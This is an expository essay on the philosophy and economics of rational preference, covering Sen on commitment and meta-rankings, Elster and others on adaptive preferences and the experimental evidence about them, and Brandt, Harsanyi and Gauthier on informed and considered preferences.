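Sen begins with the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that the first principle of economics is that self-interest alone moves every agent. Edgeworth didn't believe this about people in general, and described the man of his own century as mostly an "impure egoist". He used the principle anyway because he was applying his calculations to war and trade, where he thought moral considerations had little force. He also wanted to answer an abstract question debated by Herbert Spencer and Henry Sidgwick about how far selfish behaviour would serve the general good.

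In Edgeworth's model, if purely self-seeking traders reach an equilibrium in a competitive market, no group of them could do better by trading differently among themselves. Sen points out that this may be little comfort to someone who started with nothing. His main complaint is that Edgeworth's question was about selfish agents from the start, and economists kept using these agents in models built for other purposes. Edgeworth also argued as though people must care either about themselves alone or about everyone equally. Sen replies that most of us also act for families, friends, neighbourhoods and social classes.

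Other economists make egoism true by definition. They follow Samuelson in defining preferences by choices, and say that whatever you choose has more utility for you than the alternatives. On this view, a consistent altruist maximizes her own utility just as a consistent miser does. Sen calls this a "remarkably mute theory", because preferences defined by choices can't explain those choices.

The theory rules out inconsistent choices, but they are hard to identify. Someone who buys fish on Monday and beef on Tuesday may like variety, or may have changed her mind. Sen expected a poll of economists to find some who thought the theory unfalsifiable, some who thought it falsifiable but not yet falsified, and some who thought it obviously false.

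### Sympathy and commitment

Suppose you learn that a government is torturing prisoners. If this makes you feel sick, Sen calls your concern sympathy. If you feel no worse but think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, he calls your concern commitment. Sen thinks action from sympathy is in one sense egoistic, because helping the prisoners also relieves your own distress. In the clearest cases of commitment, a person knowingly chooses an option that will leave her worse off than another she had.

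Cudd's *Commitment as Motivation* lists voting, telling the truth and contributing to public goods among Sen's examples of commitment. Commitments aren't always admirable, since someone can make sacrifices out of loyalty to a group whose cause is bad.

We can't always tell sympathy from commitment by looking at choices. Sen retells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is indignant when he takes the large one. The second asks which apple the first would have taken. When the first says the small one, the second replies that he has what he wanted. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoys seeing his friend with the large one, he has lost nothing. His indignation suggests that he would have taken it because he thought he should, and would have felt the loss.

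Economists usually give each person a single ranking of the options and use it to represent the person's welfare, goals, actual choices and judgments about what ought to be done. Sen thinks no single ranking can represent all of these unless the person is the "rational fool" of his title, who doesn't distinguish between them. The boy's ranking of the apples by welfare differs from the ranking he would have acted on.

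### Ranking the rankings

Sen proposes describing a person by several rankings of the same options, together with a ranking of those rankings, which he calls a meta-ranking. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, describes the meta-ranking as a person's "preference over preferences".

Suppose a doctor has a free Saturday. He can stay at home (H), send a cheque to a clinic (C) or work there unpaid (W). He might have these rankings:

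| What the ranking represents | Order |
|---|---|
| His own welfare | H ≻ C ≻ W |
| What he acts on | C ≻ H ≻ W |
| What he thinks he ought to do | W ≻ C ≻ H |

He sends the cheque. An economist who knew only the middle ranking couldn't tell that sending it lowers his welfare, or that he thinks he should do more. His meta-ranking might put the bottom ranking first, the middle one second and the top one last. It can also include rankings he doesn't have, such as C ≻ W ≻ H, which he might wish he acted on. If he did, he would still send the cheque this Saturday, but he would go to the clinic on a day when he had no money to give. So he can think his preferences could be better even when the better ones would lead him to the same choice.

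The meta-ranking doesn't determine which ranking he acts on, since he places the moral ranking first but doesn't follow it. It also doesn't test his ends. The man who wants to ruin his rival could put an even more vindictive set of preferences at the top of his meta-ranking and regret that pity sometimes distracts him. According to Osmani, Sen wants people to arrive at their meta-rankings by reasoned scrutiny, but a thin theorist could accept meta-rankings without accepting this further requirement.

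### Three assumptions about self-interest

In the 1980s Sen separated three assumptions that economists often run together. Cudd and Osmani both organise their accounts of his work around them:

- Self-centred welfare: a person's welfare depends only on her own consumption and the other features of her own life.
- Self-welfare goal: her only goal is to maximize her own welfare.
- Self-goal choice: she bases her choices entirely on the pursuit of her own goals.

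A mother who suffers when her son is ill violates self-centred welfare, but she may still aim only at her own welfare when she pays for his treatment. Osmani says that Becker's models of altruism cover only this kind of case. A man who gives his savings to a distant school, though a holiday would have given him more satisfaction, also violates the self-welfare goal.

The mother wants her son to recover, the man wants the school to have the money, and each chooses a means to that end, so neither violates self-goal choice. Economists can put the boy's health and the school's budget into the utility function and calculate as before. Thin rationality has never required selfishness, so if Sen had meant only that people are often unselfish, he would have had no objection to it.

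Sen's readers disagree about how far commitment conflicts with self-goal choice. Osmani treats commitment in general as a limit on pursuing one's own goals, on the grounds that people keep commitments because they feel they ought to, whatever satisfaction they get. But this evidence counts only against the self-welfare goal, since doing what one ought can itself be a goal. Cudd thinks some commitments are compatible with self-goal choice and others are not, which seems right.

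### Two charities and a rule

Sen's strongest examples are prisoner's dilemmas, in which two people who each pursue their own goals, selfish or not, both end up with less of what they want.

Suppose one charity is raising money for a hospital and another for a school. Donors in the town will give $1 million in all. If neither charity advertises, each gets half. A campaign costs $100,000. If only one charity advertises, it raises $800,000 and the other raises $200,000. If both do, the campaigns cancel out. The table gives what is left for the hospital and then for the school, in thousands of dollars:

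| | School holds back | School advertises |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital holds back** | 500, 500 | 200, 700 |
| **Hospital advertises** | 700, 200 | 400, 400 |

The directors must decide at the same time and will never deal with each other again. The hospital does better by advertising whatever the school does. It gets 700 rather than 500 if the school holds back, and 400 rather than 200 if the school advertises. The school's director can reason in the same way, so both advertise and get 400 each, although each would have got 500 if both had held back.

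More altruism may not remove the dilemma. Suppose each director values a dollar for the other charity half as much as a dollar for her own. If both hold back, the result is worth 500 + 0.5 × 500 = 750 to each. If both advertise, it is worth 600 to each. If only one advertises, it is worth 700 + 0.5 × 200 = 800 to her and 550 to the other. So each director still serves her own goals better by advertising, whatever the other does. The dilemma disappears only if each values the other's dollars more than two-thirds as much as her own. They then hold back because their goals have changed, and they are still acting on their own goals.

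Now suppose the directors value the other charity's dollars at one half, and both hold back because they accept a rule that charities in the same town don't advertise against each other. Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, says that people can follow rules that go beyond the pursuit of their own goals, even when those goals include concern for others. On his account, the directors follow the rule even though their goals still favour advertising. Elizabeth Anderson argued in 2001 that people in this position can ask "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do?"

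### Can anyone act on a goal that isn't theirs?

In a 2005 reply to Sen, the philosopher Philip Pettit distinguished commitments that modify an agent's goals from commitments that displace them, as Cudd explains. If the hospital's director comes to care about keeping to the rule, the commitment has modified her goals, and Pettit sees no problem with that. But we ordinarily understand an action by finding something the agent wanted and believed the action would bring about. If nothing the director wants favours holding back, we can hardly understand holding back as something she does rather than something that happens to her.

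Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, acknowledge that Sen's claim looks like nonsense, because even a very submissive person can't pursue someone else's goals without making them her own. Schmid defends the claim by looking at joint action. When two people play a duet, each plays her part in something they are doing together, and it is odd to describe this as two people pursuing private goals that happen to coincide. Pettit could answer that each of them then has the goal of playing the duet together.

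Cudd poses the problem as a dilemma. If a commitment moves the director from outside, her action doesn't express her agency, but if it moves her from inside, it hasn't displaced her goals. Cudd responds that some commitments are tacit, regulating what people do without being made conscious or explicit. This may well be true of someone who gives a stranger honest directions without considering a lie. It is less helpful in explaining the directors, who know the rule and can see what they lose by following it.

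In a 2005 essay, later the opening chapter of Peter and Schmid's edited collection *Rationality and Commitment* (2007), Sen answers that anyone who lives in a society may have reasons to consider other people's goals as well as her own. He gives an example in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). You are enjoying the sunshine in a window seat on a plane when your neighbour asks you to lower the shade so that he can see his computer game. You think the game is silly and that he would be better off doing almost anything else, but you lower the shade. You recognise that he has goals of his own and let him pursue them, without making it your goal that he play the game.

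Pettit can say that your goal was to be considerate, but this may just be another way of putting Sen's point. Suppose the hospital's director learns that if she breaks the rule, the scandal will frighten three other pairs of charities into keeping it. She should break the rule if her goal is that charities keep it, but she will keep it if she treats it as a limit on how she may pursue her goals. Sen is right that in the second case she isn't promoting a result in the usual sense. But Pettit could describe her goal more narrowly, as keeping the rule herself on this occasion. Sen's and Pettit's descriptions then predict the same behaviour, and the disagreement is about whether something so narrow should be called a goal.

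### Does everything fit?

Hausman replied to Sen in the same year as Pettit, but his concern was the word "preference". He recommends that economists use it only for a person's ranking of the options in light of everything she thinks relevant. The director considers the hospital, the school and the rule, and on the whole prefers to hold back. We can still ask whether sympathy or commitment moved her, but that is a question about why she has her preference, not whether she acted on it. Hausman also avoids the charge that one ranking has to serve four purposes, because he doesn't use the ranking to measure her welfare.

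This seems the best reply to Sen, partly because it doesn't depend on whether following a rule is a goal. A director who follows the rule for its own sake still ranks holding back above advertising. Sen himself doesn't object to maximization if it is broad enough. According to Osmani, he would have people rank "comprehensive outcomes", which include both a result and the way it came about. The hospital gets $500,000 both when its director keeps the rule and when a printer's strike stops her from advertising, and she may rank the first above the second. But Sen denies that maximizing is enough to make someone rational. Pauer-Studer's *Instrumental Rationality versus Practical Reason*, another chapter of the 2007 collection, cites his example of a person cutting her toes. A thin theorist could recommend a sharper knife but would have no objection to the cutting itself.

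To illustrate Hausman's reply with numbers, suppose the director adds 60 to the value of any outcome in which both sides keep the rule. If she expects the school to hold back, holding back is now worth 810 to her and advertising is worth 800. If she expects the school to advertise, she still does better by advertising, at 600 against 550. If the school's director values the rule in the same way, the two directors are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does best to hold back as long as the other does.

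An economist who adds the 60 only after seeing the director hold back has explained nothing, which is what Sen feared from a theory that accommodates every motive. But the number can be useful if the economist estimates it beforehand. Suppose the director has kept similar rules when breaking them would have gained her 50, and broken them when it would have gained her 100. The economist can then predict that she will keep this rule if breaking it would gain her 40 and break it if the gain would be 150, and either prediction could be wrong. If no gain would persuade her to accept even a tiny risk of breaking a rule, she violates the continuity axiom, like the monk who stays in his cold cell, and no utility function represents her preferences.

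So commitment refutes the claim that people always maximize their own welfare, provided we have some evidence about their welfare besides their choices. It doesn't refute the broader claim that people choose what they rank highest in light of everything they care about. But this broader claim may have too little content. How much it has depends on whether economists can find out what people care about before observing their choices.

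## Can the way a preference was formed make it irrational?

Economists could know everything a person cares about without knowing how she came to care about it. A thin theorist doesn't need to know this, but Elster does, because in his broad theory he judges preferences mainly by how they were formed.

### The fox and the grapes

In La Fontaine's version of the fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes at the top of a trellis, can't reach them, and declares them too green to eat. *Sour Grapes* takes the fable to mean that the fox's conviction that he won't get the grapes causes him to believe they are sour.

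If the fox believes that ripe grapes are sour, he has ignored the evidence, which is already irrational under the standard model of rationality. The case is harder if he knows that the grapes are sweet but has stopped wanting them. Elster would call this preference adaptive too, because an unconscious process has lowered the value he places on grapes he couldn't reach.

Suppose a woman called Clara wanted to study medicine, but the only medical school she could attend doesn't admit women. A year later she is training as a pharmacist. There are several ways this could have come about:

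- Adaptive preference: medicine gradually came to seem dull to her because she couldn't study it. She would sincerely deny that the school's rule had anything to do with it.
- Character planning: she saw that her longing was making her miserable, and deliberately taught herself to enjoy pharmacy.
- Learning: she worked on a hospital ward for a summer and hated it.
- Precommitment: she still prefers medicine, but signed a five-year contract with a pharmacy so that she wouldn't spend her twenties reapplying. Ulysses did the same kind of thing when he had himself tied to the mast to resist the sirens. He restricted his options and left his preferences alone.
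- Manipulation: her father wanted her to stay in town, and told her false stories about doctors' lives.

Elster thinks adaptation typically lowers a person's opinion of what she can't have, while character planning raises her opinion of what she can have. Mongin objects that ordinary utility theory can't express this difference, because it has no fixed zero point. Suppose Clara originally put medicine at 10 and pharmacy at 6. She ends up preferring pharmacy by two points whether medicine falls to 4 or pharmacy rises to 12. We might be able to distinguish the two changes by asking about a third career that she has had no reason to reconsider. If she has always put teaching at 5, medicine is now below teaching if medicine fell, but still above it if pharmacy rose.

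Real cases are often mixed. Mongin discusses the example of a soldier who asks to be sent to the front. The soldier has removed the option of staying safe, as Ulysses removed the option of steering toward the sirens, but he may also hope that combat will make him braver.

### What is an autonomous desire?

Elster never fully defines autonomy. Roughly, he thinks a person's desires are autonomous if she controls the processes that form them, or at least isn't controlled by processes she doesn't identify with. He also suggests some formal criteria, two of which Mongin examines. The first is that we may presume a person's desires are autonomous if she can't have what she would like best. Clara meets this criterion if she still thinks medicine would have been better, since her desires haven't just adapted to her options. The second, which Elster offers tentatively, is that a change in the available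 options shouldn't reverse a strict preference. Clara fails this one if she preferred medicine to pharmacy when she thought she could study either, but preferred pharmacy once she learned of the rule. She wouldn't fail it if she had only become indifferent between them.

Mongin points out that the criteria can conflict, as in Elster's example of people's attitudes before and after the Industrial Revolution. These people came to want a fairer industrial society than the one they had, so they meet the first criterion. Elster thinks they also became more autonomous. But their ranking of the old society and the new one reversed, so they fail the second criterion. Mongin is also puzzled by the assumption that people before the Industrial Revolution could already evaluate the society to come.

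Elster's main purpose was to criticize utilitarians who judge social choices by how well they satisfy people's wants. If Clara no longer wants to study medicine, the school's rule does her no harm by that measure. But she stopped wanting to because of the rule, so her present wants are a poor justification for keeping it.

The preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes* separates two problems with adaptive preferences. First, if people's preferences could adapt to anything, every policy would satisfy them, and utilitarians would have no way to choose between policies. Second, satisfying an adapted preference doesn't seem good enough, because the fox in the fable would have been better off if someone had given him the grapes.

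This second point is persuasive, but accepting it means measuring how well the fox is doing by something besides his present preferences. Thin theorists can agree, since they needn't think that satisfying a preference makes anyone better off. The objection is serious for economists who use the same ranking to predict people's choices and measure their welfare.

### Do choices and setbacks change what people want?

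The best-known evidence that preferences adapt comes from an experiment that Brehm published in 1956 as *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*. Brehm had 225 women at the University of Minnesota rate eight products, such as a toaster and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. Most of them could then choose between two of the products as payment, and afterwards they rated all eight again. Brehm was testing Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which the good points of a rejected option create a tension that people try to reduce.

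The results fitted the theory. Among students who chose between products they had rated about equally, and who read nothing more about them, the chosen product's rating rose by 0.26 points on average and the rejected one's fell by 0.66. These figures are corrected for the tendency of extreme ratings to drift back toward the middle. Students who were given a product without choosing it didn't come to like it more, so ownership alone couldn't explain the rise.

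But Brehm left out 48 students who chose the product they had rated lower. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), explain why this matters. Suppose a student has always liked the lamp more than the toaster, but rates the toaster slightly higher because she is in a hurry. She will probably choose the lamp and rate it higher the next time. Dropping students like her leaves mostly those who really did prefer the product they rated higher, and their second ratings are likely to show a larger gap even if nobody's preferences have changed. Including her doesn't solve the problem if we attribute the lamp's higher second rating to her choice.

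Chen and Risen find the same mistake in a 2007 study of four-year-olds. Each child had seemed to like three stickers equally. The child chose one (A) over another (B), and then chose between B and the third (C). The children took B only 37% of the time, and the experimenters concluded that rejecting it had made them like it less. But slight preferences that the children had all along could explain this result. A child who picks A over B probably ranks the stickers ABC, ACB or CAB, from most to least liked. C is above B in two of these three rankings, so we should expect the child to take B only about a third of the time.

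To measure the problem, Chen and Risen asked 80 people to rank fifteen art prints twice and to choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose before the second ranking, and their chosen print gained 2.20 places on the rejected one, on average. The other half chose after the second ranking, but the print they later chose had already gained 1.75 places. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, 100 people chose a print they expected to take home. The gain was 1.94 places for those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after it. This difference was larger but still fell just short of significance.

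Chen and Risen also offered a proof that the design must produce a positive effect when preferences are fixed. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the proof fails in general, because fixed preferences can also produce a negative effect. They agree that the design is flawed, but think the older results are still informative.

Later experiments corrected the design. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 of these experiments, with 2,191 participants in total. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and they found no sign that selective publication explained it. So choosing seems to change preferences, though only moderately.

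Choosing may not change preferences when the choice is easy. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) had people choose between a lottery and an alternative that was randomly set to be either obviously better or obviously worse. People who had taken the lottery and people who had rejected it were later almost equally likely to choose it over a different lottery. This doesn't contradict dissonance theory, since giving up an obviously worse lottery leaves little to regret.

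Brehm's students gave up a product by choosing another, but Clara and the fox had no choice, so research on setbacks is closer to their situation. Pedersen (2020), in *Greener grass or sour grapes?*, summarizes six experiments by Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent, with 1,304 participants. Participants who received poor feedback, usually on a practice test, expected less happiness from a future success than those who received good feedback. When everyone then got a top score, the two groups were about equally happy. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, found that people adjust how desirable they find political outcomes even when they aren't responsible for those outcomes.

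So Elster's mechanism is probably real, but it is harder to say that the people in these experiments were irrational. Those who expected too little from success had a false belief, but a student who likes her toaster a little more because she picked it needn't have one, and she probably enjoys using it more.

### Contentment and deprivation

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum are concerned with people who have much more at stake, such as their health. Sen cites a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in Singur, near Calcutta. In it, 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, though there was no reason to think the widows were healthier. Sen also points out that people in Kerala live much longer than people in Bihar but report more illness.

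These figures are a strong reason not to rely on people's reports of their own condition. They are weaker evidence about preferences, because a widow who thinks her health is normal may still want very much to be well.

Nussbaum's cases in *Women and Human Development* (2000) are closer to adaptive preferences. She describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for many years. Men moved on to better-paid work that women couldn't get, and Jayamma didn't protest. Nussbaum also describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were malnourished and lacked reliable clean water. They seem not to have been angry about this until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. They then began to demand better services.

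The fox wanted the grapes before he gave up on them, but a woman who has been short of food and water all her life may never have expected anything else. We can't use Elster's criterion of preference reversal to identify her preference as adaptive, because no preference has reversed.

Nussbaum therefore judges people's situations against a list of central capabilities, the things she thinks everyone should be able to do and be, such as enjoying good health and taking part in politics. She doesn't object to all adaptation. A child who wants to fly like a bird is probably better off giving up the idea. The women without clean water have also adjusted to what they could get, but Nussbaum thinks their case is different because of what they have stopped wanting.

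### Is adaptation a mistake?

The philosopher Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth acting on. For example, a man who wanted to be a pilot but had poor eyesight might now love teaching physics, though he would probably find it dull if his eyesight had been better. It would be strange to tell him that his love of teaching is defective for that reason, and cruel to advise him to go back to longing to be a pilot.

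Bruckner separates rational adaptive preferences from irrational ones by whether the person endorses them. If Clara learned why she had lost interest in medicine and still stood by her preference for pharmacy, it could be rational even though it started as sour grapes. But her endorsement may have adapted too, since a woman who has learned to want less may also have learned to approve of women wanting less.

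In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader warns against concluding that deprived people can't choose for themselves. Suppose a woman gives the best food to her husband and sons and goes hungry. She may want to be well fed as much as anyone does, but know that she would have nowhere to live if her husband turned against her. She is then making a reasonable bargain with the options she has. An aid worker who assumes she has lost the ability to judge may overrule her when it would be more useful to help her get her own income.

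Thin theorists can express this point well because they distinguish what people prefer from what is available to them. The woman ranks eating well with a secure home first, going hungry with a secure home second, and eating well without a home last. We can't learn her first choice by watching her choose between the other two.

Khader still thinks some adaptive preferences are bad for the people who have them. Her definition covers preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions unfavourable to flourishing, and that the person would probably give up if she had better conditions and a chance to think them over. So the content of a preference matters to Khader as well as its history, though she wants people from different cultures to work out together what flourishing involves.

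One objection to any test that judges a preference by its origin is that people acquire good tastes in all sorts of ways. A woman might love Bach because her parents wouldn't buy a television, or take up medical research to annoy her brother, and we don't normally call her irrational when we find this out.

The origin of a belief seems to matter. If a man believes his business is doing well because he can't bear to think otherwise, he would have believed it even if the business were failing. We can criticize wishful thinking because it produces beliefs regardless of whether they are true. It is harder to criticize adaptation this way if we are neutral about ends, because we then have no standard by which a preference could be correct. Someone who thinks some things are more worth wanting than others can say that adaptation is unreliable because it makes us value things according to how easily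 we can get them.

### What if injustice is the cause?

Clara and the man who wanted to be a pilot may have changed their minds by the same psychological process. But Clara faced an unjust rule at the medical school, while nobody wronged the man, who had poor eyesight. The philosopher David Enoch thinks this sort of difference matters. In *False Consciousness for Liberals* (2020), he accepts that adaptive preferences involve a flaw in rationality, but doubts that the flaw has much moral or political importance. He is more interested in whether the preferences are autonomous, because this affects how much weight we should give to people's consent. He proposes that a preference can fail to be autonomous because injustice helped cause it in the right sort of way.

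This explains why the medical school can't defend its rule by pointing out that women like Clara would rather be pharmacists. Enoch needs a view about what is unjust, but he doesn't have to claim that pharmacy is less worth wanting than medicine.

He does need to explain what sort of part injustice must play in forming a preference for that preference to count for less. If Clara had become a civil rights lawyer because the school turned her away, injustice would have caused that preference too, but it would be odd to give it less weight for that reason. One possible answer is that the lawyer sees the injustice and is responding to it, while the pharmacist has adjusted to it without noticing. That seems right, but it brings back Elster's concern with processes that shape people's preferences without their awareness.

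### Can a test of origins stay neutral?

A thin theorist could adopt a limited version of Elster's test by relying on the person's own attitudes. Suppose Clara doesn't want an unfair rule to determine what she cares about. If she finds out that it has, her preference for pharmacy conflicts with her preference about how her preferences are formed, and we can point this out without saying which career is better. Similarly, if she would lose interest in pharmacy as soon as she understood why she took it up, she has a reason by her own standards to distrust the preference.

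This test is neutral about ends, but it is less useful in the cases that worry Nussbaum. If a woman knows that custom has taught her to eat last, and approves of the custom, her attitudes don't conflict. To say that something is wrong with her preference, we need either Nussbaum's view that health is worth wanting or Enoch's view that the custom is unjust. Enoch's view may give us a reason to change the custom and to discount her consent to it, but it doesn't show that she is less rational than someone who adapted to bad luck.

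None of this helps show that it is irrational to ruin a rival. A man may know exactly how he came to have that ambition and endorse it on reflection, and it may not result from any injustice.

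## Do information and reflection make preferences rational?

Clara has a reason to distrust her preference for pharmacy if she would lose it on learning how she came by it. Several philosophers and economists have proposed a more general test, which counts a person's preferences as rational when they match what she would want if she knew the facts and had thought about them properly. The test doesn't require a list of good ends, so it looks like a way to criticize what people want while staying neutral about ends.

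The best-known versions come from the philosophers Richard Brandt and David Gauthier and the economist John Harsanyi, and they give different results even in a simple case. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi describes a heavy smoker called Jack, who decides after much soul-searching that the pleasure isn't worth the risk to his health. Jack can seldom resist smoking, but he has asked for medical help in quitting. Suppose that he also wants revenge on a neighbour who reported his new garage to the council. Jack had to pull the garage down, and he now plans to kill the neighbour's roses with weedkiller.

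### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive a process he calls cognitive psychotherapy. Over a reasonable period, the person repeatedly pictures, as vividly as possible, the likely consequences of satisfying the desire and of leaving it unsatisfied. Brandt allows only information available at the time and rules out influence from praise, blame, rewards or the therapist's prestige. A therapist could show a smoker a photograph of a diseased lung but couldn't tell him that smoking is a filthy habit.

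Brandt expects this to work because he thinks we acquire many of our desires by conditioning. In *The Rational Criticism of Preferences* (1998), he says that we come to want a kind of event more if it has gone together with pleasant events in the past. This process can go wrong when people generalize from an abnormal case, fail to notice differences between similar things, overlook something unpleasant, or take over a teacher's suggestion. A passing mood or a false belief can also lead it astray. Reflecting on such facts can weaken or strengthen a preference. Unlike Elster, Brandt doesn't count a preference as defective just because it has a bad history. Someone who took up the violin to please a teacher has a rational desire to play if she still wants to after thinking about this.

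If Jack began smoking at sixteen to look like his older cousins, he may well lose that desire after a few sessions of cognitive psychotherapy, but he may still crave nicotine. Brandt says that hunger and thirst depend on chemical imbalances in the body rather than on conditioning, and a craving for nicotine could be similar. If the craving survives therapy, it is rational by Brandt's definition. Harsanyi finds this unacceptable. He asks why an addict who has already judged that he would be better off without the drug should let a psychological procedure he doesn't control decide the matter. If the therapy fails, he can try medication or hypnosis.

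Brandt can reply that Jack needn't act on every rational desire. Whether an act is rational for Jack depends on everything he would want with the facts vividly in mind, including being alive at seventy. So smoking the next cigarette could be irrational even if the craving for it is rational. This answer is reasonable about the cigarette, but it is still odd to call a craving rational when Jack has thought it over and would pay to be rid of it.

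*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical chapter on his theory, explains the oddity by saying that Brandt has distinguished psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational from irrational ones. If any desire that survives the therapy is rational, a craving can be rational just because it is hard to remove. The chapter also considers a reading on which a desire survives only because the person recognizes it as rational. But then Jack would need a way to recognize rational desires independently of the therapy, and Brandt would have to say what it is.

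It is harder to predict what will happen to Jack's desire for revenge. If somebody else reported the garage, Jack will probably stop wanting to hurt this neighbour when he finds out, and Harsanyi and Gauthier could criticize the desire for the same reason. If the neighbour did report it, Jack has to repeatedly picture the dead roses, the man's face and the likely court case. He may start to feel sorry for the neighbour, or he may look forward to the revenge even more.

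### Harsanyi's true preferences

Harsanyi set out his own test in an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). A person's manifest preferences are the ones his behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. His true preferences are the ones he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned about them as carefully as possible, and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Harsanyi later called these "informed preferences".

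Harsanyi combines this with a principle of preference autonomy, according to which the ultimate criterion of what is good or bad for someone can only be that person's own wants and preferences. He thinks it makes sense to say that a man wants something bad for him only if we mean that it conflicts with what the man prefers at a deeper level. In his example, a gifted young man chooses to become a historian rather than a mathematician. An observer could argue that the young man has misjudged his abilities, his chances of a job, or how long his interest in history will last. But Harsanyi thinks it would be quite inappropriate to argue that mathematics is intrinsically more valuable if the young man has no wish to choose on that basis.

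Jack smokes, but his informed preference is to quit. Harsanyi points out that "Jack's desire to smoke is stronger" could mean that he feels it more intensely, that he acts on it, or that he would rather satisfy it than the desire to quit. It may be true in the first two senses but is false in the third, which Harsanyi thinks is the one that matters. If another smoker weighed the same facts with the same care and decided to carry on, Harsanyi would accept that as an informed preference too. He says the same about pain-killing drugs. Most terminally ill patients would presumably want them, but Freud refused strong ones in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly.

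If Jack wants revenge only because he is furious, Harsanyi can say that Jack isn't in a state of mind conducive to rational choice. But if Jack is calm six months later and still wants to kill the roses, the desire could be one of his true preferences. Harsanyi excludes it by a separate rule, that we must leave out "clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" when we add up people's preferences to decide what would be best for society. He argues that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards Jack could not oblige us to help him hurt somebody else.

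Sen and Williams object that this exclusion is "a simple moral one" and that no purely formal constraint could capture it. If an antisocial preference is one whose satisfaction prevents other people from satisfying theirs, the definition covers everybody who enters a competition. If it is a preference directed against other people's preferences, the definition covers Harsanyi's own objection to envy. They also see a technical problem. Suppose Jack would pay a $300 fine to have the roses dead. His utility function represents a single ranking that includes both money and dead roses. To remove the malice, we have to decide how he would rank the remaining outcomes without it, and that ranking may not be consistent enough to yield a utility scale.

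Harsanyi can accept that he excludes these preferences on moral grounds, since he says they may well be true preferences. In his later paper he recognizes only two standards for evaluating a preference: the person's own informed preferences and the morally protected interests of others. Jack's plan fails the second standard, so Harsanyi has given the neighbour's friends a good reason to stop Jack without giving them a reason to call him irrational.

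### Gauthier's considered preferences

Gauthier (1986) can't use moral standards to filter preferences, because he wants to derive morality from rational choice. In *Morals by agreement*, he rejects the view that preferences are simply choices. He thinks a preference has a behavioural side, shown in what a person does, and an attitudinal side, shown in what the person says. He calls a preference "considered" if the two sides agree and it is stable under adequate experience and reflection.

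Jack says he would rather quit smoking, but he keeps smoking. Because his words and behavior conflict, he has no considered preference either way. Harsanyi would rely on Jack's sincere judgment, whereas Gauthier's test reveals the conflict without resolving it. Jack could resolve it by giving up either cigarettes or the wish to quit.

Jack's preference for revenge does better on Gauthier's test. He tells his friends about it, he has bought the weedkiller, and he has had all winter to reflect. Gauthier might say that Jack lacks adequate experience if he has never taken revenge on anyone. But by that standard, a man who had taken revenge several times and enjoyed it would pass more easily than a man who never had.

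Gauthier doesn't require people to care about their own future either. In a passage quoted by the blog Crawl Across the Ocean (2009), he says that prudence is rational only for people who, after reflecting fully, prefer to be prudent. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes a twenty-year-old who knows that at sixty she will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but finds sixty too far away to worry about. Brandt hopes that facts and logic could remove her desire to smoke. If they don't, and after full reflection she still doesn't mind what happens to her at sixty, Gauthier's view doesn't count her as irrational.

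Murray (1998), in *Unconsidered preferences*, raises a dilemma for philosophers who, like Gauthier, base morality on agreements that serve people's considered preferences. If something outside the agent's own view determines which preferences are considered, those preferences may not move him to act, though the theory requires that they do. If the agent's own view determines it, a considered preference is just whatever he prefers now, and the word "considered" adds nothing. Harsanyi nearly concedes this second point about his own test. An outsider can work out a person's informed preferences using better information than the person has, but the person himself can use only his own best information, which he has already used to form his actual preferences.

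Murray seems to go too far in saying that a subjective test would be idle. Jack's preference for smoking fails Gauthier's test because it conflicts with what Jack himself says, and he could notice this without help. A bigger worry is that so many people may be like Jack. *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (2006) cites much evidence that bears on economists' usual assumption that people's preferences are coherent and considered. If few preferences pass the test, Gauthier's theory will hardly apply to most choices.

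### Can more information make a judgment worse?

Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), argues that vivid information can distort preferences as well as correct them. In one of his examples, someone would no longer want to eat in company if he kept vividly in mind what goes on inside other people's bodies. He would believe nothing false, and he would have repeated the exercise as often as Brandt requires, but it seems wrong to conclude that his ordinary wish to have dinner with friends is irrational.

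Brandt might answer that disgust usually fades with repetition, and that if this man's disgust didn't fade, that would be a fact about him. Harsanyi can give a better answer, that a disgusted man isn't in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. But he then needs to say which states of mind are conducive to it. If he picks them by whether they lead people to want sensible things, he is no longer neutral about ends.

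In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Velleman (1988) discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor considering a job in Los Angeles. Brandt advises the professor to ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman objects that the answer may depend on how the professor represents the facts. He could read a table of January temperatures or imagine walking to work without a coat. He could picture the beach first and then the traffic, or the traffic first. The facts are the same, but he might want the job after one exercise and not after another, and Brandt gives no reason to treat either as correct.

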